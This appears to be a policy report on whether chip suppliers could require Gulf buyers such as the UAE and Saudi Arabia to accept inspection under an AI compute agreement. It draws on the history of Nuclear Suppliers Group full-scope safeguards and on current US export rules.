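# Making inspection a condition of chip supply to the Gulf states

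## Gulf AI computing and the suppliers it depends on

Advanced AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of calculations in parallel, as training and running large AI models requires. A handful of companies supply almost all of them, and the governments of the countries where those companies operate control who may buy. The Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have capital and cheap energy and want to become centres of AI computing, but none of them makes such chips. Because they depend on foreign suppliers, those suppliers could require them to accept inspection under an international agreement on AI before shipping chips. There is a precedent in the nuclear trade, where suppliers came to refuse reactors and fuel to countries that would not open their whole nuclear programme to inspectors. No such agreement on AI is in force, and as of early December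 2026 no chip supplier is known to attach such a condition to its sales.

### The supply chain

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the advanced AI chips on the open market. AMD, also Californian, is its main rival, while Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. Journalists usually call these chips GPUs (graphics processing units), after the video-game hardware they developed from.

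Nvidia owns no chip factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan, and joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make that memory in quantity. TSMC depends on ASML, in the Netherlands, which is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and on American and Japanese companies for much of its remaining equipment. Most chip designers use software from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. China has a separate, weaker supply chain, and its best-known chip designer is Huawei.

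Export controls ordinarily apply to goods that leave a country's territory, but most of these chips are made in Taiwan. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule, part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The rule covers a chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the factory that made it or a major piece of the factory's equipment is itself a product of such technology. All of TSMC's advanced production lines use American tools, so its AI chips meet the test. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies whatever the destination. BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing chip exports around the world, according to *BIS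 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

A data centre in Abu Dhabi that buys Nvidia chips made in Taiwan needs an American export licence (government permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer) or an exemption from one. The Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments also have export controls, mostly on earlier stages of the supply chain.

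### What the Gulf states are building

Announcements about Gulf data centres often fail to distinguish between the size a site could eventually reach, the chips Washington has approved, and the chips in operation. They also measure sites in megawatts (MW) and purchases in numbers of chips. An order by Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, of about 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips requiring 14 MW gives a rough conversion of 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, one gigawatt (GW, 1,000 MW) would power around 430,000 Blackwell chips, but fewer of the next generation, Vera Rubin, which draws more power.

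The largest plan is the UAE-US AI Campus, which was announced in May 2025 during President Trump's visit to the Emirates and is planned to reach 5 GW. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full campus would use power equivalent to a quarter of the country's present demand. The developer is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother. Construction has begun only on the first phase, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Its first 200 MW were due to come online in 2026, and *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* (El Colombiano) described them as almost finished.

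The United States has approved chip purchases in much smaller amounts. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* reported that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. By the conversion above, 35,000 chips need about 80 MW, well under half the capacity that Stargate UAE was to open first. The comparison is loose, because other companies with data centres in the Emirates, including Microsoft, have obtained their own licences.

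War appears to have since changed the plan for the rest of the campus. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iran began firing on Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March its strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, four people familiar with the project told Reuters that the 5 GW would now probably go to a network of sites around the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Scattered and buried sites would be harder for inspectors to find and to watch from outside than a single campus in the desert.

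Saudi Arabia is building its AI computing through Humain, which launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns 51% of it, and the oil company Saudi Aramco has owned the other 49% since 1 November 2026, according to Arab News. The gap between plans and hardware is wider here than in Abu Dhabi. Humain plans about 3 GW of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, and the business newsletter EnterpriseAM gives a target of 1.7 GW for 2027. The expanded deal that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 covers at most 84 MW, about a twentieth of the 2027 target. Of this, 14 MW of Blackwell chips were due to be installed in the last quarter of 2026. The other 70 MW, planned from mid-2027, still depends on final agreements, and The National reported that 50 MW of it would serve an American customer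 that the companies did not name.

Humain has other suppliers, including AMD, with which it plans a joint venture of up to 1 GW by 2030. It also said in November 2025 that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States, about 17 times what Washington had just authorised for it. At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, 100 MW are under construction as part of a 360 MW first phase. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, has signed a preliminary framework for up to half of the 100 MW, starting in late 2027. Saudi state financing announced in November 2026 again puts power well ahead of chips. One loan pays for chips that draw about 25 MW, while another pays for substations and grid connections that could carry up to 1 GW.

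Qatar started later than the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025. Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman are much smaller markets for AI chips and have mainly ordinary commercial cloud capacity. In practice, a supply condition would apply to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and perhaps Qatar.

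### What an AI compute agreement could limit

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power. An AI compute agreement would be an international agreement that limits or monitors large-scale AI computing. Proposals concentrate on compute because governments can see and count it more easily than algorithms or data. Algorithms can spread as ideas and data can be copied in minutes, but a large cluster of chips fills a building and draws as much power as a town, and the chips come from very few factories.

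Such an agreement could cap the number of calculations used to train any one model, the size of a cluster, or the stock of chips in each country. A looser version would set no cap and only require governments to declare their large clusters and let others monitor what happens in them.

A cap on training shows what is at stake for the Gulf. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a treaty might borrow that figure. A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the peak. The 35,000 chips that Washington authorised for G42 would then deliver:

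35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 33 days. The estimate is crude, and the best models of 2026 probably took more than 10²⁶ operations. Still, a purchase that is modest compared with the 5 GW plan is already large enough that a serious agreement would cover it.

Verification means the checks that parties to an agreement use to find out whether the others comply. Under a compute agreement, inspectors would first have to confirm that the chips a government declares exist and stay where it says they are. They can do much of this by counting. Showing that no large cluster runs somewhere undeclared is harder, and depends on where the chips came from. Inspectors can compare the declarations with sales records from Nvidia or TSMC, but those records omit chips from suppliers outside the agreement. Even a correct count does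 not reveal whether a forbidden training run is under way, because the same chips train new models and answer users' requests to existing ones. An operator could also divide one run among several buildings. American export rules use the term "linked data centres" for facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a single whole, and a treaty would need a similar term, especially if the Emirati campus becomes a network.

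The agreement does not have to begin with the Gulf. Most of the largest models come from American and Chinese companies, so a limit would have little purpose unless it bound both countries.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported it from a Chinese commerce ministry briefing. Days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except in what they call the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence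 Dialogue", in line with Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Since then, the agenda has covered risk but not quantities of compute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the most specific commitment the talks have produced, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that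 no written statement from the meeting contains it. The commitment has no verification, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that a further round of the dialogue was set for 27 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither has shown interest in a compute agreement. At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported. A UN process would give the Gulf states a seat from the start, whereas other countries would settle a bilateral deal before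 it reached them. Chips remain a point of contention. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a generation behind Blackwell, was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had placed few orders for it.

### Keeping chips from China and enforcing a treaty

The United States already attaches conditions to chips in the Gulf, but they are far from treaty verification. Under the most recent one, in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide substantial computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 300 Blackwell chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power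 in third countries.

Parts of this system would be useful to an inspector. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs new American authorisation for chips it already has if it later starts to serve such customers above the threshold. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers. The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, observes that BIS appears to be claiming power over a service sold by non-American companies, although its earlier guidance held that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations.

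All of this depends on who the customer is. Humain plans to set aside 50 MW for its American client. If that client has no Chinese parent, the November rule does not limit how large a model it may train there. An AI compute agreement would cover the same hall like any other, whatever the client's nationality, and the inspectors might answer to a body that included China. The results would go to all the parties, not only to the Commerce Department. A full-scope compute condition, the counterpart of the nuclear suppliers' rule, would go further and open all of a buyer's large AI computing to verification, including any that ran on Huawei chips.

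CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the Saudi and Emirati partnerships could give Washington a way to influence emerging international AI rules, because American governance and technical safeguards would be built into the infrastructure. It is harder to say whether the governments that control the chip supply could require a Gulf buyer to accept verification under a treaty that also bound the United States. It is also unclear whether the buyer would still comply once the chips were in its own buildings and Huawei was offering others.

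## How nuclear suppliers came to require inspection of everything

Nuclear exporters took eighteen years to agree to sell only to countries that opened their whole nuclear programme to inspectors. India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 started the discussion, and exporters reached agreement at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992. In between, several exporters adopted the condition on their own while others kept selling without it. By 1992 India, Pakistan and Israel had bombs or the means to make them, so the common rule came too late to stop the countries that had done most to prompt it.

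### The treaty rule and its gap

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since March 1970. It allows a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep its weapons. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state. If such a country joins, it promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. Safeguards are checks carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body in the United Nations system. Its inspectors audit records of uranium and plutonium, seal containers, and run cameras and detectors inside plants.

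Article III.2 of the treaty, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bars members from providing a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless safeguards apply to the material. This added little for buyers inside the treaty, which had already accepted inspection of everything. For buyers outside it, suppliers read the article as requiring only facility-specific safeguards, meaning inspection of the supplied items and the sites that use them. Such a country could import a reactor under safeguards and build another nearby without inspection. Imported fuel would free its own uranium for the uninspected reactor, and its engineers could work on both.

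The article did not define the equipment it covered. From 1971, fifteen states met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to draw up a list. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. Suppliers had to get the buyer's promise not to use the goods for explosives, make sure the goods were under IAEA safeguards, and require the same terms for any re-export. The Zangger Committee (2005) told that year's NPT review conference that it was discussing whether to add full-scope safeguards, the inspection of all of a country's nuclear material and activities wherever they came from. Its paper for the 2026 conference lists the same three conditions.

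On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian research reactor that ran on American heavy water. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, notes that CIRUS had no safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. Canada and the United States accused India of breaking its promises of peaceful use, but inspectors had never had the right to check them.

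### Why the suppliers could not agree in the 1970s

The United States responded by inviting Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to agree on common export terms. They met in London from 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States wanted a new body because France, a major exporter, would not join the committee that interpreted the NPT. France considered the treaty discriminatory and had not joined it.

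The seven governments quickly agreed on a trigger list, on requiring buyers to promise not to use the goods for explosives, and on guarding the goods against theft. They could not agree on how much of the buyer's programme inspectors had to see. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven in favour and two more that would go along if France did. France refused. Its officials wanted to harmonise the rules only enough to stop suppliers from winning orders by setting looser conditions. They also feared a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee in which each Western ally could veto exports to the Soviet bloc.

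Britain tried to get round the refusal with a "contamination" scheme, under which any plant that safeguarded material passed through would also come under safeguards. Inspection would then spread through a buyer's programme without anyone having to demand all of it at once. American officials expected France to dislike this almost as much as full-scope safeguards. They hoped it might then accept a compromise in which only sensitive exports, such as equipment for enriching uranium, would trigger inspection of the buyer's whole fuel cycle. Neither idea reached the final text, and in late November 1975 the French government accepted a version without full-scope safeguards.

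The group had fifteen members by the time it published its guidelines. The IAEA issued the guidelines as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), because the group had no legal existence of its own. Paragraph 4 allows the transfer of trigger-list items only when IAEA safeguards cover them. The guidelines also extend inspection somewhat beyond the shipment. A buyer of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built during an agreed period, since it might have copied the design.

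Several Eastern members thought this too weak. Poland and Czechoslovakia wrote to the IAEA that they would supply only countries whose entire nuclear activity was under safeguards, and the Soviet Union promised to keep working for that rule, so the Cold War was not what blocked it. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak 1993) attributes the deadlock to commercial interest, without singling out any country. Strulak was a Polish diplomat who had taken part in the London meetings and chaired the 1992 meeting. Stewart's documents point to France and its policy, inherited from President de Gaulle, of keeping its distance from the NPT. Both accounts can be true, since France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, and West Germany had sold Brazil the technology for a complete fuel cycle.

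The group held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. President Carter had taken office in 1977 determined to stop reprocessing everywhere, and he started an international study of fuel cycles. Joseph Nye, one of his officials, later told Stewart that the study put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely. France opposed further meetings because it expected developing countries to protest that the suppliers were ganging up on them.

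The interruption helped Pakistan, which was buying parts for uranium centrifuges in Europe. As early as 1976 Britain had information that Pakistan wanted inverters, common industrial devices that change the frequency of an electric current. A few types can drive centrifuges, but inverters were not on the trigger list, so the guidelines did not apply to them. Britain began approaching other governments one by one in October 1978, two years after the first warning. It started with five countries that it believed made suitable inverters, then approached six more that might be able to. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have produced joint controls on such goods even without agreement on full-scope safeguards, though nobody can test that.

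### Suppliers that acted alone

Canada made full-scope safeguards a condition of its own exports in 1976. By Strulak's count Australia and Sweden followed in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978. No other supplier on his list joined them until Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990.

In March 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred exports of reactors and fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not have IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. After a transition of about two years, the requirement applied to existing customers as well as new ones. The president could waive it if he found that refusing an export would seriously harm non-proliferation or American security, but Congress could overrule him.

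The hardest test of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 was Tarapur, a power station north of Mumbai with two American reactors. The United States had promised in 1963 to supply its fuel for thirty years. India admitted inspectors to Tarapur but not to the rest of its nuclear programme. In 1980 Carter approved further fuel shipments despite the Act. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them through by two votes. The dispute continued until 1982, when the two countries agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

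India made no concessions on its other sites. The Tarapur reactors kept running under their existing facility-specific safeguards, and the United States lost its position as supplier. France broke no commitment to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines required safeguards only on Tarapur itself. When only one exporter imposes a condition, the buyer can switch suppliers instead of accepting it.

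### The condition of 1992

The obstacles were gone within about two years. At the NPT review conference in 1990, the safeguards committee recommended that suppliers require inspection of all of a buyer's current and future nuclear activities. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that had bought much of its equipment from companies in the group's member countries. By March 1991 France had signalled that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. Stewart argues that de Gaulle's distance from the treaty made less sense after the Cold War and had begun to hurt French credibility on disarmament.

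The group met again in The Hague in March 1991, and in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992. In Warsaw its 27 members declared that they would require full-scope safeguards for all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. British officials noted afterwards that most members already had some such policy, but that "the terms varied and implementation has been patchy". Few members therefore had to give up much, and those that had required less of buyers lost their advantage.

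A year later, in Lucerne, the members wrote the condition into the guidelines. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2000) contains a later edition with the full wording. Under paragraph 4(a), suppliers should transfer trigger-list items only to a state that has brought into force an IAEA agreement requiring safeguards "on all source and special fissionable material in its current and future peaceful activities". The agreement must be in force, not just signed, and must cover uranium from the buyer's own mines, material from suppliers outside the group, and plants that do not exist yet. Suppliers, who before Warsaw had to know where their own goods were, now had to know what inspectors could see in the whole country.

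The requirement has two exceptions. Paragraph 4(b) allows a sale to a country without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, when the supplier considers the sale essential for the safe operation of an existing plant and safeguards apply to that plant. The supplier must inform the other suppliers but does not need their approval. Paragraph 4(c) exempts agreements and contracts concluded on or before 3 April 1992. For a country that adopted the guidelines later, the cut-off is the date of adoption, which gave late joiners an incentive to sign deals first. Exempt sales still require safeguards on the supplied items, and suppliers agreed to bring these contracts under the full condition as early as possible.

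The group also tried to stop goods from reaching countries that refused full-scope safeguards by way of other countries. According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an overview by NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, members called on all other exporters to adopt the condition. In 1994 they strengthened the rules on re-export. A country that does not require full-scope safeguards must get the original supplier's consent before it re-exports trigger-list goods.

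The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export law and decides on its own licences. The group has no penalty for a member that ignores them, and any change to the text requires unanimous consent.

### The states that accepted and the states that refused

Most non-nuclear-weapon states had joined the NPT and already met the condition. Six countries with substantial nuclear programmes had stayed outside: Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, India, Pakistan and Israel. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted full inspection in the early 1990s, but the dates and their motives make it hard to credit the suppliers' policy.

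Argentina and Brazil had been rivals under military governments. Civilians returned to power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and by 1988 the two presidents had visited each other's enrichment sites. In 1990 the countries renounced nuclear explosions, and the following year they set up a joint inspectorate. They signed a full-scope agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, four months before the Warsaw meeting, so the group's common condition cannot have caused the signature. Supplier pressure may still have played some part, because Germany, whose industry was building reactors in both countries, had made full-scope safeguards a condition of its own exports in 1990. The agreement entered into force only in 1994, and by then further delay would have put trade with every major supplier at risk. Improved relations explain why the two governments wanted inspection, and the suppliers'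 policy probably helped get the agreement through their parliaments.

South Africa had six finished bombs when President de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990. It joined the NPT in July 1991, again before the Warsaw meeting. The United States had stopped fuelling its research reactor in the 1970s, and South Africa had responded by enriching uranium itself, in a plant that also produced the material for the bombs. It disarmed when its security improved. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Soviet support for its neighbours was ending, and a government preparing to give up white minority rule wanted to end the country's isolation. Access to nuclear trade was one of many benefits of ending that isolation.

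Israel depended least on suppliers. France had agreed in the 1950s to build Israel's Dimona reactor without IAEA safeguards, and Israel has no nuclear power stations that need foreign fuel, so by 1992 exporters had almost nothing left to withhold from it.

Pakistan wanted foreign reactors, but Canada cut off fuel and support for the Karachi reactor in 1976, and France cancelled its sale of a reprocessing plant. Pakistan learned to make the Karachi fuel itself and built a bomb through enrichment, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European consortium and parts that no trigger list covered. It still refused inspection of all its nuclear sites because its quarrel with India mattered more to it than any reactor sale.

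Three decades of refusal by suppliers led India to accept inspection of more of its nuclear sites, but not of its whole programme. India built its own reactors after 1974, but it had little uranium, and by the mid-2000s fuel shortages kept many of them running well below capacity. To obtain imports, it agreed to separate its civilian sites from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards. The other eight stayed closed to inspectors.

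The condition did put states that remained outside at a disadvantage. The group's official history, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, records that almost all licence refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. The condition may also have discouraged other governments from starting such programmes, though there would be little evidence of this. None of the six cases shows that suppliers' refusal to sell made a government give up a weapon it still wanted.

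### Breaches and waivers

Russia was the first member to test the new rule. It planned to sell India power reactors and argued that the sale was exempt as an existing deal under a 1988 agreement. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, recounts that the United States asked for evidence of an actual contract for the reactors and never received any. Russia went ahead with the sale.

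In January 2001 Russia also shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, this time under the safety exception. This stretched the exception's wording, since a reactor that runs short of fuel can shut down safely. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, 32 of the 34 members had declared beforehand that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. Their objection had some effect, because Russia suspended supplies in 2004, but it resumed them in 2006 and few members protested. By then the United States had announced that it wanted to sell reactors to India too.

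American law and the group's guidelines both blocked that plan. Washington first considered asking the group to lift the full-scope requirement for India if India met specific criteria. Instead the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped for Indian orders, insisted on an exception for India alone that mentioned no criteria or conditions. Hibbs reports that American diplomatic pressure overcame several members' reservations. The group approved the waiver by consensus on 6 September 2008.

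The waiver permits exports to India for use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. The accompanying statement notes steps India had taken voluntarily, including separating its sites, tightening export controls and continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members must report the transfers they approve and may call a meeting if they consider it necessary. The waiver does not automatically end the trade if India tests again. For India, suppliers had in effect gone back to the 1978 standard, which required inspection of the sites that used the imports.

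China relied on the exemption for deals made before a country joined the group. When it joined in 2004, it declared two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan as existing business and mentioned no others. In 2010 it announced two more there and claimed that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States contested this, and China, like Russia before it, produced no contract. The group eventually stopped pursuing the matter, and China has since built more reactors near Karachi.

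China's plan to supply Pakistan with more reactors predated the Indian waiver. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China would wait to announce them until the American agreement with India had gone through. The waiver gave China a precedent to cite and weakened its critics' position. Pakistan got its reactors with safeguards on those sites and kept the rest of its programme closed to inspection.

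### Why stronger inspection did not become a condition

Iraq was an NPT member with full-scope safeguards throughout the 1980s. Inspectors checked the material it declared, but its weapons programme used undeclared material and sites. The case helped bring about the Warsaw agreement, but it also showed how much full-scope inspection could miss.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, research that does not involve nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples. The protocol is meant to let them establish that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct.

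Suppliers required full-scope safeguards but did not go on to require the Additional Protocol. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) explains why. The Nuclear Suppliers Group encouraged adoption of the protocol in 2000 and discussed requiring it in 2005 and 2006, but members did not agree. By 2021 the group had 48 members, any of which could block a change, and some had not adopted the protocol themselves.

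Brazil and Argentina had not signed the Additional Protocol, and Belarus had signed but not brought it into force. Since the guidelines also apply to sales between members, requiring the protocol immediately would have cut all three off from foreign fuel and parts for their reactors. China was supplying Pakistan, which had no protocol either. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that includes some of the suppliers, argued that the requirement would violate the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT.

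In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a narrow version that covers only enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers must have the Additional Protocol in force or, until then, take part in a regional inspection arrangement that the IAEA has approved. The alternative suited Brazil and Argentina, whose joint inspectorate qualifies. Bowen proposed that the group require the protocol for all exports, with either a grace period of several years or an exemption for existing contracts like the one it granted in 1992. He conceded that another exemption could again invite misuse. When he wrote, 57 UN member states had no protocol in force, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman but not the UAE.

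The main difference from 1992 was what the members themselves would have had to do. Once France had decided to join the NPT, every member could meet the full-scope condition or was exempt from it as a nuclear-weapon state. Requiring the protocol would have hurt several members as buyers, and each of them could veto it because decisions had to be unanimous.

### Trade limits in two other treaties

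The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has its trade rules in the treaty itself. Members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits. Every country eventually joined, but the effect of the bans is difficult to separate from that of the money on offer. China and India had refused to join without help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had created a fund to pay developing countries for the change. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Substitutes were becoming available, and no government thought its survival depended on the chemicals.

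The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to the nuclear case, because its members must accept inspection of their chemical industries. Since April 2000 they may not trade with non-members in a class of chemicals that have industrial uses but can also be used to make weapons. The prospect of losing markets helped persuade the United States to ratify. American chemical companies lobbied for the treaty, and the Senate approved it days before it took effect in 1997. The convention now has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed. These governments care less about access to the chemicals than about the military balance. Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes, and inspectors later concluded that its declaration had been incomplete.

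### What the condition depended on

Suppliers could require full inspection only if no other exporter of comparable goods was ready to take over the sale, and this mattered more than anything else. Canada and the United States could not obtain full inspection alone in the 1970s, and after 1992 a determined member could still supply what the others withheld. The need for consensus let France block the condition for years, but once the condition was adopted, it also prevented any one member from repealing it. Russia and China therefore had to claim exceptions rather than change the text. Those claims did damage, but they concerned two buyers, and most members kept applying the condition to everyone else.

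Suppliers also had little need to invent an inspection standard. The NPT had already defined full inspection, the IAEA was carrying it out in dozens of countries, and buyers could qualify by signing an agreement that many others had accepted. Suppliers were asking the countries that refused to do what their neighbours already did, and they lost few customers by insisting on it. An AI compute agreement would have to establish such a standard before anyone could make it a condition of trade.

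Suppliers had leverage over a buyer only as long as it needed something more from them. Power reactors need fuel and parts for decades, which explains why a uranium shortage brought India to negotiate, while Israel never had to. Under the group's revised guidelines, published by the IAEA (2006), a supplier and a buyer that expels inspectors after delivery should work out other means of verification, and a buyer that rejects them should return the goods on request. A government willing to expel inspectors may well refuse to return a reactor, which would leave the supplier with the option of cutting off fuel.

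Finally, the result depended on why a government objected to inspection. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had largely lost their military reasons for secrecy by the time they opened their programmes, and trade with the suppliers was worth more to them than a nuclear option they no longer wanted. India, Pakistan and Israel still saw a threat that they thought only nuclear weapons could deter, so they kept their weapons and accepted higher costs, slower programmes or dependence on a single friendly supplier.

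## The conditions the United States attaches to Gulf chips today

Gulf buyers have needed an American licence for advanced AI chips since October 2023, when BIS extended controls aimed at China to about forty other countries. All six Gulf monarchies were then in Group D:4, the BIS category for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Officials feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China or serve Chinese companies from within the Gulf. Most of what the United States has since demanded of Gulf buyers stems from that fear. No published rule or licence term refers to an international agreement on AI.

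### Approving the data centre

In the autumn of 2024 BIS began allowing foreign data centres to qualify as "validated end users", which could receive chips without the seller needing a licence for each shipment. To qualify, an operator had to identify its current and prospective customers, describe how it protected its buildings and networks, report to BIS, and let American officials review the site in person. The United States also wanted assurances from the host government. No other American export rule has come so close to the nuclear suppliers' facility-specific safeguards. No Gulf data centre appears to have obtained the status.

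Companies were also negotiating their own terms. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two firms signed a binding agreement that gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. G42 had already begun to phase out Chinese hardware. But the agreement bound only the two companies, and they have not published it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied terms like these to most of the world. It let the United States and eighteen close allies buy freely and continued to bar almost all sales to arms-embargoed countries. Every other country, including all the Gulf states, faced a ceiling on its imports over three years. BIS expressed the ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), its standard measure of a chip's power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number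 of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The national ceiling of 790 million TPP equaled about 50,000 H100s.

A buyer could get past the ceiling in several ways:

- A country that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could double its allowance.
- A company that met American security standards could apply for its own quota, equivalent to as many as 320,000 H100s over two years.
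- Small orders needed no licence at all. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the limit was 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade law firm's summary from the time, describes the bargain as access to the largest clusters for companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

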